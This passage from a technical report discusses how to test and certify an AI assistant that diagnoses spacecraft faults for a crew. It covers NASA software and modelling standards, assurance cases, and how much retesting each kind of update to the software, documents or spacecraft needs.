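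Hodson and colleagues warn that designers sometimes consider only harmless failures, such as a unit going dead, and overlook units that do the wrong thing. The warning also applies to a monitoring assistant, because one that stops working is usually less dangerous than one that confidently recommends the wrong repair. But their guidance is mainly about physical faults, such as wear and radiation damage, rather than design defects, which a backup running the same trained network would share.

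NASA's software engineering rules (NPR 7150.2D) address design defects by requiring tests of safety-critical code to exercise every decision in the program and every condition that affects one. This works for a rule such as "if flow is low and the pump is on, raise an alarm". A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its millions or billions of stored numbers. The code that multiplies them contains few decisions, so a handful of inputs could exercise all of it while leaving nearly all of the network's behaviour untested. NASA's separate software assurance standard (NASA-STD-8739.8) adds independent checks of the hazard analysis and testing, but the people doing those checks face the same difficulty.

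Under NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, teams report where their data came from, how well the results match reality and how uncertain the results are. The standard suits an engineering model of a cooling loop, and the simulator used to test the assistant should meet it too. Applying the standard to a language model is much harder, because a crew can ask the model almost anything and engineers cannot easily define the range of questions they have tested.

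One option is an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. According to *TX10 — Autonomous Systems*, a NASA project is due to deliver a worked example, a certification process and software tools by November 2026. The example is a spacecraft that navigates by itself near the Moon, so it will not directly settle how to certify an assistant that advises a crew, but the format could still suit one. For instance, a team claiming that the crew can recover from a wrong diagnosis would have to support that with results from crew trials, not the software's accuracy.

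### Retesting after a change

A change to the software, the documents or the spacecraft can make earlier test results invalid. Anderson and Simske recommend putting every update through the full cycle of tests, logging it and keeping old versions in case the crew has to go back. They would also limit how much a system that learns in flight can change. Repeating every crew trial after each corrected manual page would be impractical, so the amount of retesting should depend on the change:

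| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| A procedure | Check that searches return the new version, then rehearse it on a simulator |
| A repair or rewiring | Update the engineering model and rerun faults in every system the change affects |
| A retrained detector | Rerun all stored faults and some new ones, then run silently beside the old version |
| A new language model | Repeat all tests of its answers, plus crew trials with wrong advice |

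Engineers should compare versions of the assistant fault by fault. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 test faults and the new one finds 93, but misses four that the old one found. The overall detection rate is higher, but a crew that has learned to rely on the assistant to catch those four faults is worse off.

Changes to data need testing, just as changes to code do. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* describes software for Gateway, NASA's lunar space station project. Because their schedule limited changes to the flight software, the developers used data to combine simpler behaviours into a response to a sudden loss of contact with Earth. This method is sensible, but it means a spacecraft can behave differently without any new code. NASA's software requirements call for acceptance tests of uploaded data and rules that affect how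 software behaves.

During a flight to Mars, engineers on Earth could run most of these tests before sending an update. The crew would then test the update on the spacecraft's computer with a short set of recorded faults, and keep using the old version while the new one ran silently. If a fault appeared during the changeover, the crew would follow the old version because they would know its weaknesses.

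Backups need regular tests even when nobody has changed anything. An earlier, undocumented incident had broken the California antenna's final mechanical safeguard, which had gone without adequate testing for an unknown length of time. A crew's equivalent backups are the heartbeat alarm, the manual controls and the printed procedures, and each needs a scheduled test during the flight.
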